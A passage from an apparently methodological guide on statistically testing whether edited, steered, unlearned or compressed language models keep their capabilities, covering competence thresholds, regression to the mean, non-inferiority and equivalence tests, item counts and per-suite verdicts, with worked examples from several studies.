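In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison because both scores come from the same questions. They made a model unlearn facts about invented authors and checked whether it could still answer questions about real ones. One score was the probability that the model assigned to the reference answer. The other was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording of the model's own answer matches the reference. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.058 on probability and 0.886 on ROUGE-L. After 60 steps, the probability score had risen slightly to 0.063 while ROUGE-L had fallen to 0.776, so a tester who looked only at the probabilities would have missed the damage.

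The tester should try the scoring methods on the unedited model, choose one under which it is clearly competent, and use that method for both models. The tester must make this choice before anyone sees the edited model's results. If the edited model then fails because it can no longer answer in the required format, the tester should report this separately from a loss of knowledge, though it is still a loss for users who need the format.

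### Selecting the items that the baseline got right

The tester can also check competence on each item. A difficult suite may contain thousands of questions that the unedited model can't answer and a few hundred that it can, and a loss of capability would show up on those few hundred.

von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, take this approach. They asked large models to edit the weights of a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, for example to update a fact or make it avoid certain words, and then checked whether its other answers had survived. Their control set included arithmetic, factual questions, copying exercises and questions close to the target of each edit. They counted only the 2,288 controls that the original model answered correctly, and measured the share that the edited model still got right. The results ranged from 2,060 (90%) with edits by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash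 to all 2,288 with edits by GLM 5.3, which had hardly changed the behaviour it was supposed to change.

In the paired table, this measure is d ÷ (b + d), which ignores the items in cell c. In the earlier 1,000-item example, where the two models' scores were equal, it is 600 ÷ 750, or 80%. *ForgetBench* (2026) uses a similar measure for facts added by editing, counting a loss only when a model answers correctly in one round and wrongly after the next round of edits. The measure is undefined if the model has no correct answers to start from, which rightly prevents an incompetent model from getting a perfect score.

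However, this method can show a loss even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model samples its answers at random and has an 80% chance of getting each of 1,000 items right. On the first run it gets about 800 right. If the tester runs the same unedited model again on only those 800, it will get about 640 right, an apparent loss of 20%. If the tester reruns the whole suite instead, the model will also get about 160 of the 200 items it missed the first time, so its score will still be about 80%.

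This is regression to the mean. The model got the selected items right on the first run partly through ability and partly through luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. The size of the effect depends on how consistent the model's answers are across runs. If the model always gets half of the items right and has a 60% chance on each of the others, it still averages 80%, but the false loss is 15%. If it gives the same answers on every run, the false loss is zero.

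The number of runs matters too. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) measures how many initially correct answers stay correct across eight presentations of each question, with no edit involved. It stops counting a question after one wrong answer, even if the model later gets it right again. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right at each presentation would keep only about 21% of its initially correct answers through all eight.

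von Csefalvay and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their Gemma model always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. But even a model that gives identical answers on every run can have made lucky guesses. Under Harmon and colleagues' assumptions, about 62% of the correct answers from a model that scores 35% on a four-option suite are lucky. If an edit changed nothing except how the model guesses, three quarters of those would become wrong, and the model would seem to lose 46% of its correct answers without forgetting anything.

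Requiring a minimum number of correct answers doesn't solve this. In one experiment on further training in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) counted lost answers only on tasks where the original model got at least 200 items right, out of up to 512. This makes the percentages steadier, and it's right to base the rule on the original model. But a model that guesses on 512 two-option questions gets about 256 right and passes. The rule is also stricter than necessary for a task such as SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems they excluded because the model got too few right. The model has to produce a number, so the chance level is close to zero and even a fairly low score leaves room to measure a loss.

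The tester can avoid this by selecting the items on one set of runs and comparing the models on another. For example, the tester could run the unedited model five times, keep the items it gets right at least four times, and then have both models answer those items again. In the 80% example, the unedited model would score about 80% on the new run, not 100%, and an edited model that also scored 80% would have lost nothing. Kim and colleagues use a similar rule to decide what a model has memorized, counting a fact only if the model reproduces it consistently across sampled answers. If the model doesn't sample, repeating the run won't help, but the tester can change the order of the options or the wording of the questions.

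The result then applies only to the selected items. A 3-point loss is about 23 questions on 750 selected items but 30 on the full suite of 1,000, so the tester should say which set the margin refers to.

### Suites that are too hard or too easy

A competence threshold discards hard suites, which are often the ones people care about, and for a small model it can discard most of the suites. Under the 3-point rule above, it would discard 16 of Cloe's 27, including MMLU as the researchers scored it and GSM8K, where the original model solved only 4% of the problems. But a suite on which the score can fall by only 4 points can't provide good evidence that a capability was preserved. If users need arithmetic, the tester should look for easier problems that the unedited model can solve. If there are none, the model has little arithmetic ability to preserve, and the claim of preservation should not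 include it.

A more serious worry is that thresholds give the developer another way to choose results. In the Cloe study, ARC-Challenge has 10.7 points of headroom and RACE has 10.3. A developer who had already seen Cloe's score could set a reasonable-sounding threshold of 12 points, which would exclude both suites and remove the worst result, ARC-Challenge. The developer should therefore fix the threshold in advance. This is easy because the check needs only the unedited model. The developer can run the baseline, apply the threshold and publish the list of accepted suites before testing the edited model.

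Singh was similarly careful about the order of the work in the compression audit. Singh declined to calculate one ratio about five weeks early because that would have meant looking at part of the results before the planned date. The final report should also list every excluded suite with its baseline score, chance level and verdict of *uninformative*, so that readers can see what remains untested.

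A suite can also be so easy that a badly damaged model still passes. A competence threshold doesn't catch this, because the unedited model usually scores well above the threshold on an easy suite. Cloe kept between 83% and 89% of the original's raw score on five suites of reading, common sense and simple science, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, became 12.1 times worse on LAMBADA, which tests the prediction of a passage's last word. Chance correction reveals some of the damage on the five easier suites, but they only require the model to rank a few options, which a model can often do long after it has stopped writing well.

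Suresh and Hariharan may have found the same problem in knowledge editing. Their scores on the standard measures, which mostly compare the probabilities of two possible answers, matched the published results for AlphaEdit, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. A bug in the text-generation code was probably part of the cause, and replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models' output. The edited models' output stayed incoherent, and the researchers could not tell whether the editing or another fault in the code was responsible.

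A tester can check whether a suite is too easy by running it on a version of the model that is known to be damaged, such as one quantized to very few bits. If that version scores almost as well as the original, the suite is unlikely to detect the smaller losses that an ordinary edit might cause. The tester should then add harder items that the unedited model can still answer.

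## Setting the acceptable loss and the number of items

Once the tester knows which suites the unedited model can handle, they still have to choose the margin and the number of items. These depend on each other, because halving the margin takes four times as many items.

### When the edited model loses no items

Some control sets are too small to rule out a substantial loss. Suppose a developer corrects one fact in a model, then asks 20 unrelated questions that the unedited model answered correctly, and the edited model gets all 20 right. If the edit had made the model fail 14% of all such questions, a random sample of 20 would still include none of the failures about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the true loss rate is below about 14%.

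If the edited model loses none of n items, the largest loss rate r that the result leaves open satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

which makes r roughly 3 ÷ n. The table shows how many items it takes to exclude a given loss rate, with and without one loss.

| Loss rate to exclude | Items if none is lost | Items if one is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

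The tester has to choose a column before the run. Someone who plans for 59 items, loses one and then adds 34 more gets a second chance that the calculation doesn't allow for. Allowing no losses is also strict, because an edit that breaks only 1% of items would fail the 59-item test about 45% of the time.

The loss rate is the share of the baseline's correct answers that the edited model gets wrong, which differs from the fall in score. On a suite where the baseline scores 75%, a loss rate of 4% lowers the score by at most 3 points, and by less if the edited model also gains some items. Ruling out a 4% loss rate requires testing 74 items that the baseline answered correctly and finding no losses. This method suits edits that change almost no answers, such as a well-targeted correction of one fact. An edit that changes many answers will almost certainly lose some of the 74, even if it gains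 as many on other items.

### Three tests on one example

A larger suite usually shows both losses and gains. Suppose the margin is 3 points and both models answer 200 items. Only the unedited model gets 13 of them right and only the edited model gets another 11 right, so the score falls by 1 point and the discordance is 12%.

McNemar's test asks whether the two models differ at all. It uses only the items lost (b) and gained (c):

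(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 4 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.17

This gives a p-value of 0.68, so the difference is far from significant. But if the edit had truly lowered the score by 3 points, McNemar's test on 200 such items would have missed the drop about three quarters of the time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that a non-significant p-value can occur either because the two models are equivalent or because the test was too small to detect a difference.

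A non-inferiority test asks whether the loss is smaller than the margin. The tester calculates the standard error of the loss, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample of items to another:

standard error = √[(b + c) − (b − c)² ÷ N] ÷ N

Here it is 2.4 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 5.0 points. That is above the margin, so the edited model fails.

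An equivalence test also checks whether any gain is smaller than the margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one for losses and one for gains. The edited model must pass both, which it does if the whole 90% interval lies between a 3-point loss and a 3-point gain. Here the interval runs from a 5.0-point loss to a 3.0-point gain, so the model fails this test too.

The next table adds larger samples with the same shares of lost and gained items, and a case in which the edited model improves.

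| Items | Lost / gained | Change in score | McNemar's p-value | 90% interval | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 / 11 | −1 | 0.68 | −5.0 to +3.0 | fails | fails |
| 2,000 | 130 / 110 | −1 | 0.20 | −2.3 to +0.3 | passes | passes |
| 8,000 | 520 / 440 | −1 | 0.01 | −1.6 to −0.4 | passes | passes |
| 2,000 | 90 / 150 | +3 | 0.0001 | +1.7 to +4.3 | passes | fails |

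After a 1-point fall, the developer could truthfully report "no significant drop" with either 200 or 2,000 items, but only the 2,000-item test gives evidence that the model kept its capabilities. With 8,000 items, the drop is significant, but the model still passes because the loss is clearly below 3 points.

Claiming that an edited model has kept its capabilities means claiming that it hasn't lost much, so a non-inferiority test is normally the right one. An equivalence test is useful when a gain would also be a problem. For example, a researcher who wants to use a compressed model as a stand-in for the original needs its scores to be neither much lower nor much higher.

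Krishnamachari's recipe uses a 95% interval instead of a 90% one. This lowers the risk from 5% to 2.5% of wrongly passing a model whose loss equals the margin, but it requires about 27% more items. Either interval is reasonable if the tester reports which one they used.

Inconclusive results are common. Singh ran McNemar's test and an equivalence test with a 2-point margin on 1,398 public comparisons, mostly of compressed models from around 2023. Of these, 69% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. The share was 78% among 309 comparisons from one vendor's newer compressed models. Many of these comparisons have few items, partly because the collection treats each MMLU subject as a separate comparison.

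### Calculating the number of items

The tester can calculate in advance how many items a non-inferiority test needs. Each item contributes +1 to the loss if only the unedited model gets it right, −1 if only the edited model does, and 0 otherwise. If the edit causes no overall change, the variance of these contributions equals the discordance D, so the standard error of the loss over n items is √(D ÷ n).

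To pass, the measured loss has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin m. But the measured loss varies around zero even if the edit is harmless. To give a harmless edit an 80% chance of passing (a power of 80%), the pass mark has to be 0.842 standard errors above zero. The margin must therefore cover both distances:

m = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(D ÷ n)

Solving for n gives

n = 6.18 × D ÷ m²

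With a discordance of 0.12 and a margin of 0.02, the test needs 1,855 items (using the unrounded constant). Ignoring the pairing and treating the results as two unrelated samples would raise the number to 7,722.

The discordance of 0.12 is the median in Singh's collection of public comparisons. The table gives the median discordance for three suites and the number of items needed at each margin. GPQA is a set of deliberately difficult science questions.

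| Suite | Median discordance | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.048 | 333 | 749 | 2,993 |
| GSM8K | 0.077 | 527 | 1,184 | 4,735 |
| MMLU | 0.140 | 962 | 2,164 | 8,656 |
| All suites | 0.120 | 825 | 1,855 | 7,420 |

GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, which is enough for a 2-point margin if the discordance is typical. But a quarter of the GSM8K comparisons had a discordance of about 0.198 or more, and at that level a 2-point margin requires 3,068 problems.

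These numbers assume that the edit causes no true loss. If it causes a small one, the test has to distinguish that loss from the margin, so m in the formula becomes the margin minus the true loss. With a discordance of 0.12 and a 2-point margin, a true loss of half a point raises the requirement from 1,855 items to about 3,300, and a true loss of 1 point raises it to about 7,420. A developer who expects some loss should include it when calculating the number of items. Otherwise, the most likely verdict is *undetermined*.

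### Why discordance sets the number

GPQA needs about a third as many items as MMLU, even though it is harder. The unedited models in Singh's collection had a median score of 37.3% on GPQA and 49.2% on MMLU. An item that both models get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Only the items on which the two models differ make that difference uncertain, however hard the suite is.

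The difference between the GPQA and MMLU figures may come more from the models than from the questions. Singh's counts for GPQA and five other suites add up to exactly the 309 comparisons from the vendor's newer models, while those for MMLU, GSM8K and three others add up to the 1,398 older comparisons. The GPQA and MMLU figures therefore almost certainly come from different models and compression methods. The newer group had a median discordance of 0.048, the same as GPQA's, and the older group had 0.137, close to MMLU's. For any one pair of models, the numbers of items the two suites need may be much closer than these figures suggest.

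A low item count also doesn't make GPQA a good suite for these models, whose median score is only about 12 points above guessing.

### Testing for gains as well as losses

The item counts in the table give 80% power to show non-inferiority, although Singh describes them as the counts needed to show equivalence. With 1,855 items and a discordance of 0.12, an edited model with no true change fails the 2-point test for losses 20% of the time and the test for gains another 20%, so it passes both only about 60% of the time.

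To pass both tests 80% of the time, it can fail each one only 10% of the time. That changes 0.842 in the derivation to 1.282, and the formula becomes

n = 8.56 × D ÷ m²

For the same discordance and margin, this gives about 2,570 items. The appendix that explains Singh's method justifies the 5% level for each one-sided test but doesn't adjust the power for having to pass both tests. With that adjustment, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 3,000 items on MMLU, 1,040 on GPQA and 1,640 on GSM8K. The standard GSM8K test set has fewer items than that.

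For a claim that concerns only losses, Singh's published numbers are correct.

### Measuring the discordance in a pilot

Singh's figures all come from compressed models, and Singh warns against applying them to suites or compression methods outside the collection. The figures are even less reliable for steering, where the discordance depends on the vector and its strength. Researchers testing a steered model should measure the discordance in a pilot, using the planned strength and items from the tuning set.

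Suppose the pilot has 300 items, and on 36 of them only one of the two models is right. The estimated discordance is 12%, but with so few items the true value could easily be 15%. Planning for 15% raises the number of items needed for a 2-point margin from 1,855 to about 2,320. If the discordance in the real test is higher still, the test remains valid, since the tester calculates the interval from the real results, but the interval will be wider and the verdict is more likely to be *undetermined*.

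Random sampling of answers adds discordance that has nothing to do with the edit. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each item right, it will get 32% of items right in one of two runs and wrong in the other. With that much discordance, testing against a 2-point margin takes nearly 5,000 items. Averaging four runs per item for each model cuts this to about 1,240 items, but each model still has to produce about 5,000 answers. With averaged scores, the variance of the differences between the two models' item scores replaces D in the formula. The same substitution should work for essays marked on a scale, which Singh derives but hasn't tested.

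The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Krishnamachari gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in a single run and treats them as a million separate experiments. In a test suite, the equivalent mistake is to count ten questions about the same passage as ten unrelated questions. If the edit makes the model misread the passage, the model may start to fail several of them at once. If each passage has ten questions whose differences have a correlation of 0.1, the tester needs 1.9 times as many items, or about 3,525 instead of 1,855.

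Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in *PRISM*, a study of steering models that call software tools. One of their tests has 800 responses per condition, but these come from 40 scenarios, each run four times in each of five languages, and the scenarios belong to only 19 families of related requests. They calculate their intervals by resampling whole families, so the repetitions don't make the results look more precise than they are.

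### What 64 questions can show

Raj's GSM8K check shows how little a small suite can establish. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, but the intervals supported a decrease for only 14 of the 56 combinations tested. All 56 used the same 64 questions, and the steering strengths were chosen using a 3-point margin on other benchmarks.

If the discordance was 0.20, the 95% interval around each result would extend about

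1.96 × √(0.20 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points in each direction. A combination with exactly the average fall would have an interval from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 21. At the same discordance, a non-inferiority test with 64 questions would need a margin of about 14 points for a harmless edit to pass 80% of the time. A 3-point margin would take 1,374 questions.

The 56 results together are still good evidence that steering often harmed arithmetic. If steering never caused harm, one or two of the intervals would support a decrease by chance, but 14 did. The combinations aren't 56 independent tests, though, because they share the same questions and, within each model, the same baseline answers. The average also doesn't show which combinations did no harm, and a developer needs to know that to choose a steering strength.

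### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on what people will use the model for. Suppose a customer service model answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 90% right, so it gives 1,000 wrong answers. A 1-point loss in accuracy would add 100 wrong answers a day, and a 3-point loss would add 300. The people running the service can decide how many extra mistakes they would accept for a cheaper model or a friendlier tone. Krishnamachari also recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement, such as a service agreement, instead of a round number.

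The margin should also be a small share of the headroom, well above the noise floor, and smaller than the score gap between the original model and any cheaper alternative. If a smaller unedited model scores only 4 points below the original, a developer who accepts a 4-point loss from compressing the original may have no reason to use the compressed model.

Different suites can have different margins. A hospital might accept a 3-point loss on general knowledge but only half a point on drug doses. The smaller margin needs 36 times as many items at the same discordance, so the tester should check early whether a large enough suite exists.

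If it doesn't, Singh suggests running more items, widening the margin and stating it, or reporting the difference and its interval without claiming equivalence. The tester should widen the margin only before seeing the edited model's results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough for any result to pass. In the 200-item example, a developer who saw the upper limit of 5.0 points could then declare a loss of 6 points acceptable.

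Testers should fix the number of items in advance for the same reason. A tester who keeps adding items and stops as soon as the upper limit drops below the margin will pass harmful edits more than 5% of the time.

A margin that is too small for the number of items in the suite can also make steering look more harmful than it is. Raj acknowledges this for the 1-point margin. At a discordance of 5%, that margin requires about 3,100 items per benchmark, roughly twice as many as Raj had.

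### If nobody set a margin beforehand

A tester who didn't set a margin can still report the smallest margin the data support, which is the upper confidence limit on the loss. In the 2,000-item example with a 1-point fall, the tester could report with 95% confidence that the loss is no more than 2.3 points.

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that researchers should normally report this number instead of a pass or fail. If the confidence level is fixed at 95% beforehand, the reported limit will be above the true loss at least 95% of the time. Readers can then compare the limit with the loss they can tolerate, whereas a pass at a fixed margin gives them all the information they need only if that margin matches their own. In the example, someone who can tolerate a 3-point loss could use the model, but someone who can tolerate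 only 1 point would need more evidence.

In the PRISM study, for example, Bonás and colleagues chose steering strengths under the same rule for every model, that accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks could fall by at most 5 points. They applied the rule to the measured drop on separate tuning data, so it wasn't a test of the final results. On the 914 final cases, the changes ranged from a fall of 2.84 points to a gain of 1.20. For the largest fall, the smallest loss the data could rule out would be about 4.7 points if the discordance was 0.12 and about 5.3 if it was 0.20. A reader therefore needs the discordance to know whether the data rule out a 5-point loss.

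Koobs and Koning also discuss two objections. Campbell and Gustafson point out that the data always pass at a margin chosen this way, so it isn't really a test. Ng argues that an identical repeat of the experiment would pass at the same margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a method should be judged by how well it supports decisions, and that an upper limit supports them at least as well as a pass-or-fail result.

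The objections are right that the developer shouldn't write that the model "passed at a 2.3-point margin", because that suggests the model could have failed the test. But neither objection undermines the statement that losses above 2.3 points are ruled out, which is an ordinary confidence limit. Clinical trial regulators still expect a margin set in advance, and the verdict *preserved* should require one too.

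The developer also has to fix the confidence level before the test. In the same example, the upper limit is 2.3 points at 95% confidence but just under 2.0 at 90%. A developer who wanted to advertise a loss of "less than 2 points" could switch to 90% after seeing the results, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Koobs and Koning use e-values to let testers choose the confidence level after the test. An e-value measures evidence and averages at most 1 if the true loss is as large as the margin, so a value of 20 or more would then occur at most 5% of the time. Calculating an e-value for every possible margin gives a curve of margins and confidence levels, and readers can choose any point on it. Because the curve allows this choice, the margin at any one level is usually wider than a limit designed for that level alone. Testers can also multiply e-values from independent tests, so a second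 team could add evidence from new items without starting again.

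## Reaching a verdict for each suite

The tester should judge each suite separately, using a competence threshold, a minimum number of items and a margin set for that suite before the test. The claim that an edit preserved a model's capabilities holds only if every suite named in the claim gets the verdict *preserved*.

The tester can assign the verdicts in this order:

1. If the lower confidence bound on the unedited model's score is below the competence threshold, the suite is *uninformative*, whatever the edited model scores.
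2. If even the smallest plausible loss exceeds the margin, the suite is *degraded*.
3. If the largest plausible loss is within the margin and the suite has enough items, it is *preserved*.
4. Otherwise it is *undetermined*.

The smallest and largest plausible losses are the one-sided 95% limits from the previous section.

The minimum number of items matters because the formula for those limits breaks down on very small suites. Suppose both models solve the same 33 of 60 coding problems. The standard error is then zero, so the formula gives zero as the largest plausible loss. But ruling out a 3-point loss takes 99 items, even with no losses.

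One degraded suite refutes the overall claim. If no suite is degraded but some are undetermined or uninformative, the claim might be true, but the test hasn't shown it.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer compresses a model and tests it on four suites with a 3-point margin. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The developer will accept missing a loss of up to 10% of the above-chance score, so the competence threshold is 30 points above chance, which is 55% for four-option questions and 30% for tasks where guessing scores close to zero.

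The knowledge suite has 1,500 four-option questions. The score falls from 68.0% to 67.2%, with 66 questions lost and 54 gained. The lower bound on the change is −2.0 points, so a loss of 3 points or more is implausible and the verdict is *preserved*.

On 1,300 maths problems, the score falls from 74% to 66%. The edited model fails 156 problems that the original solved and solves 52 that the original failed. The interval for the drop is 6.2 to 9.8 points. Even a drop of 6.2 points is more than twice the margin, so the verdict for the suite is *degraded*.

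The code suite has only 60 problems. The edited model lost 3 and gained 3, so both models score 55%. The verdict is *undetermined* because the lower bound on the change is −6.7 points, even though this looks like the best result of the four suites. If the true discordance is 10%, as observed here, the developer would need nearly 700 problems for a harmless edit to pass 80% of the time.

The last suite has 450 expert-level questions with four options each. The score rises from 26.4% before the edit to 26.9% after it. The unedited model may have been guessing on every question, because its score was only 1.4 points above chance and the lower bound on that score, about 23%, is below chance. The suite is therefore *uninformative*. Adding more questions of the same difficulty wouldn't help, because the unedited model would still have little or no knowledge that the edit could remove.

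The claim that the compressed model kept its capabilities is therefore false. The developer can still say that the loss in general knowledge was within 3 points, as long as the same sentence or table gives the loss in maths.

### What an average hides

The verdict from a single overall number would have depended on how the developer calculated it. The plain average of the four changes is −2.1 points, which is within the margin, but pooling all 3,310 items gives −3.4 points, which is outside it. Either number would have hidden the model's 8-point loss in maths.

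Adding confidence intervals doesn't solve this. If the edited model lost 70 items on the expert suite and gained 72, the 90% interval would run from −4.2 to 0.0 for the plain average and from −4.5 to −2.4 for the pooled result. Both intervals include −3, so both verdicts would be *undetermined*, even though the maths suite alone leaves no doubt that the edit did damage.

The plain average looks acceptable partly because it includes two suites that provide almost no evidence. Removing the expert questions changes it to −2.9, and removing the code problems as well changes it to −4.4. When the unedited model is guessing on a suite, the change in score will usually be close to zero, so including several such suites can make almost any edit look safe.

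The pooled result depends on how many items each suite has. If the knowledge suite had 2,500 questions instead of 1,500 and the same 0.8-point loss, the pooled change would be −2.8 points, within the margin, even though the model would be no better at maths.

If the average of k suites is allowed to fall by the margin, one suite can fall by k times the margin when the others don't change. With four suites and a 3-point margin, one suite can lose 12 points, or more if the others improve.

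### How often every suite will pass

Testers can claim that every suite is preserved without the usual correction for the extra chances of a false result from running several significance tests. They make this claim only if every suite passes its own test. If the claim is false, at least one suite has a true loss at least as large as the margin, and that suite has at most a 5% chance of passing. Requiring other suites to pass as well can't increase the risk of a false claim.

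The cost is that a harmless edit is more likely to fail. If each of four independent suites gives a harmless edit an 80% chance of passing, the chance that it passes all four is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

For an 80% chance of passing all four, the edit needs about a 95% chance of passing each one. The table shows how many items this requires, assuming 12% discordance, a 3-point margin and no true loss.

| Suites in the claim | Chance that all pass at 80% power each | Power each suite needs for 80% overall | Items per suite |
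|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% | 825 |
| 2 | 64% | 89.4% | 1,118 |
| 4 | 41% | 94.6% | 1,409 |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | 1,784 |

Testing a claim about ten suites therefore requires a little over twice as many items per suite as testing a claim about one. If the results are positively correlated, for example because two suites share passages, the chance that all the suites pass will usually be higher than the table shows.

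A correction is necessary if the developer wants to choose the suites after seeing the results. Suppose an edit lowers the score on four suites by exactly the margin, and each suite is tested at 5%. The chance that at least one passes by mistake is about 19%, and a developer who then claims preservation on "the suites that passed" runs that higher risk of error. Testing each suite at 1.25% brings the total risk back to 5%. The same correction limits the chance of wrongly calling at least one suite degraded.

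### Protecting three benchmarks at once

Raj's steering study uses a rule close to this one. It covers four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and seven behaviours, including agreeing with the user, refusing requests and preferring short-term rewards. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gives the 56 combinations mentioned earlier. For each combination, Raj chose a layer from the behavioural results alone and then tested four strengths at that layer. Raj picked the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the lower bounds for MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge all within the budget.

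Using the worst bound made sense because the benchmark that limited the steering depended on the model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three models. A tester who set the limit using only MMLU could have allowed steering too strong for those three.

Raj then fixed each setting and tested it on new items, with 1,500 each from MMLU and HellaSwag and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and all three lower bounds were again within the budget. The last column of the table, which isn't from the study, gives the discordance above which a benchmark with 1,500 items would fail even if the score didn't change.

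| Budget | Nonzero settings | Survived on new items | Discordance at which an unchanged score fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) | above 4% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) | above 35% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) | above 98% |

At first sight, the 37.5% suggests that most of the settings chosen under the 1-point budget damaged the models. The steering itself was reliable, since 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so the failures came almost entirely from the capability tests. But, as the previous section noted, those tests were small for such a tight budget. With 1,500 items and a discordance of 4%, the lower bound for an unchanged score is

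−1.96 × √(0.04 ÷ 1,500) ≈ −0.010

or about −1 point, so any higher discordance makes the setting fail. (This assumes that the bound is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval. With a one-sided bound, the limit would be about 5.5%.) For comparison, the newer compressed models in Singh's collection had a median discordance of 4.8%.

A harmless setting can also fail by chance, because any drop below the unsteered score on any of the three benchmarks is enough to fail it. At a discordance of 4%, its measured score on each benchmark would be lower about half the time, so it would pass all three only about one time in eight. If the discordance was as low as 2%, harmless settings would pass at roughly the 37.5% rate Raj found. That rate could therefore occur with or without real damage.

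The number of items explains much less at 3 points, where an unchanged score would pass at almost any realistic discordance. Yet 11 of the 55 settings failed the capability test. Raj's selection method probably contributed. It picks the most effective strength within the budget, and stronger steering usually does more harm, so many of the chosen settings were probably close to the limit. A slightly worse result on the new items would push them over it. A developer who wants a setting to pass again should leave some room, for example by choosing the strength under a 2-point budget and testing it under a 3-point one.

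The survival rates can't be used to rank the models. Under the 1-point budget, Mistral did best. 4 of its 5 nonzero settings survived, while none of Llama 2's 3 did. Under the 3-point budget, Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14, and Qwen did best, with 12 of 14. The groups are so small that one or two settings can change the order.

Passing all three benchmarks also didn't protect abilities that Raj hadn't included. The settings chosen under the 3-point budget raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, by 6.6% on average and lowered scores on the 64-question GSM8K check. Two of the settings sometimes kept the Llama 3.1 model from finishing its answers. After 4,096 tokens, 7 of 24 answers were unfinished with steering against refusal, and 5 of 24 were unfinished with steering toward making things up. None of the three protected benchmarks requires a long answer, so this problem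 couldn't have appeared in their scores.

### Studies that combine benchmarks

Many studies add or average their benchmark results, usually because they have many methods or settings to compare. Yang and colleagues used a set of tests called SteerScope to compare 23 methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, on two Gemma models. They measured how strongly each method made a chosen concept appear in the model's answers, and eleven possible side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the question, academic knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. They divided each change by the range of its scale, so a fall of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2 counted as 0.1, and averaged the eleven results.

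On this composite, no activation steering method beat a well-written prompt. Any method that made the concept appear more strongly also had larger side effects on average. For example, the A-PSR method raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model, with a composite side effect of 0.11.

A reader can learn little about any one ability from that 0.11. Every measure could have got worse by 11% of its range, or two could have got worse by about 60% while the other nine stayed the same. The damage was uneven on a separate set of English prompts in the same study. With A-PSR at a fixed strength, relevance to the question fell by 24% of its range and fluency by only 3%. A developer who needs the model to answer the question would care far more about the drop in relevance than about the composite.

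Gains can also cancel out losses in the composite. A model that gained 5 points on MMLU and lost 5 in mathematics would have the same composite as one that hadn't changed. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved a model's results on tasks such as MMLU, and that these gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the steering direction. They also suspect that a floor effect hid some of the damage to the smaller model.

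They checked whether their main result depended on weighting every measure equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often some other method beat the prompt on both concept strength and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, this happened in fewer than 0.2% of draws for either model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it happened in 11% of draws for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one. The comparison between methods is therefore fairly robust, but less reliable for a user who cares about only one or two abilities. The ranking of the methods also varies from one measure to another.

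In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a sum to choose the settings for an edit meant to stop models drifting away from their usual helpful persona in long or emotional conversations. Their code measures how far each activation points in a direction associated with that persona and raises any value below a fixed minimum to that minimum. They tried different minimums and groups of layers in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 70 billion.

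For each setting, they added up the percentage changes on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions (541 items), general knowledge (1,400), arithmetic (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). They then looked for the settings that reduced harmful answers most for a given total drop in benchmark scores. The best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, and they report no loss of performance.

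The sum makes it easy to compare dozens of settings on one chart, but a gain in following instructions can cancel a loss in arithmetic. Percentage changes also count a fall from 80% to 72% the same as a fall from 20% to 18%, although users lose four times as many correct answers in the first case. Lu and colleagues show the four scores separately for the settings they chose, so readers can check for a large loss. They could also have chosen the settings by their worst benchmark, as Raj did. Their three larger benchmarks had enough items for separate verdicts. At a discordance of 12%, a harmless edit would have an 80% chance of passing with margins between about 2.3 and 3.7 points.

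A common combined score in unlearning is "model utility", from the TOFU benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). A model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of those authors. TOFU then tests what remains by applying three measures to questions about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts, which gives nine scores. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these scores, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

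A harmonic mean is stricter than a plain average because one score near zero pulls the result toward zero. But it can still hide a serious loss in one score. If all nine scores are 0.8 and one falls to 0.4, model utility falls only from 0.80 to 0.72. The drop is even smaller if another score was already low. With eight scores at 0.8 and one at 0.1, model utility is 0.45, and halving one of the higher scores lowers it only to 0.42. The result then depends mostly on the measure where the unedited model was weakest, which is usually the least informative about preservation.

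### Separate verdicts for separate models

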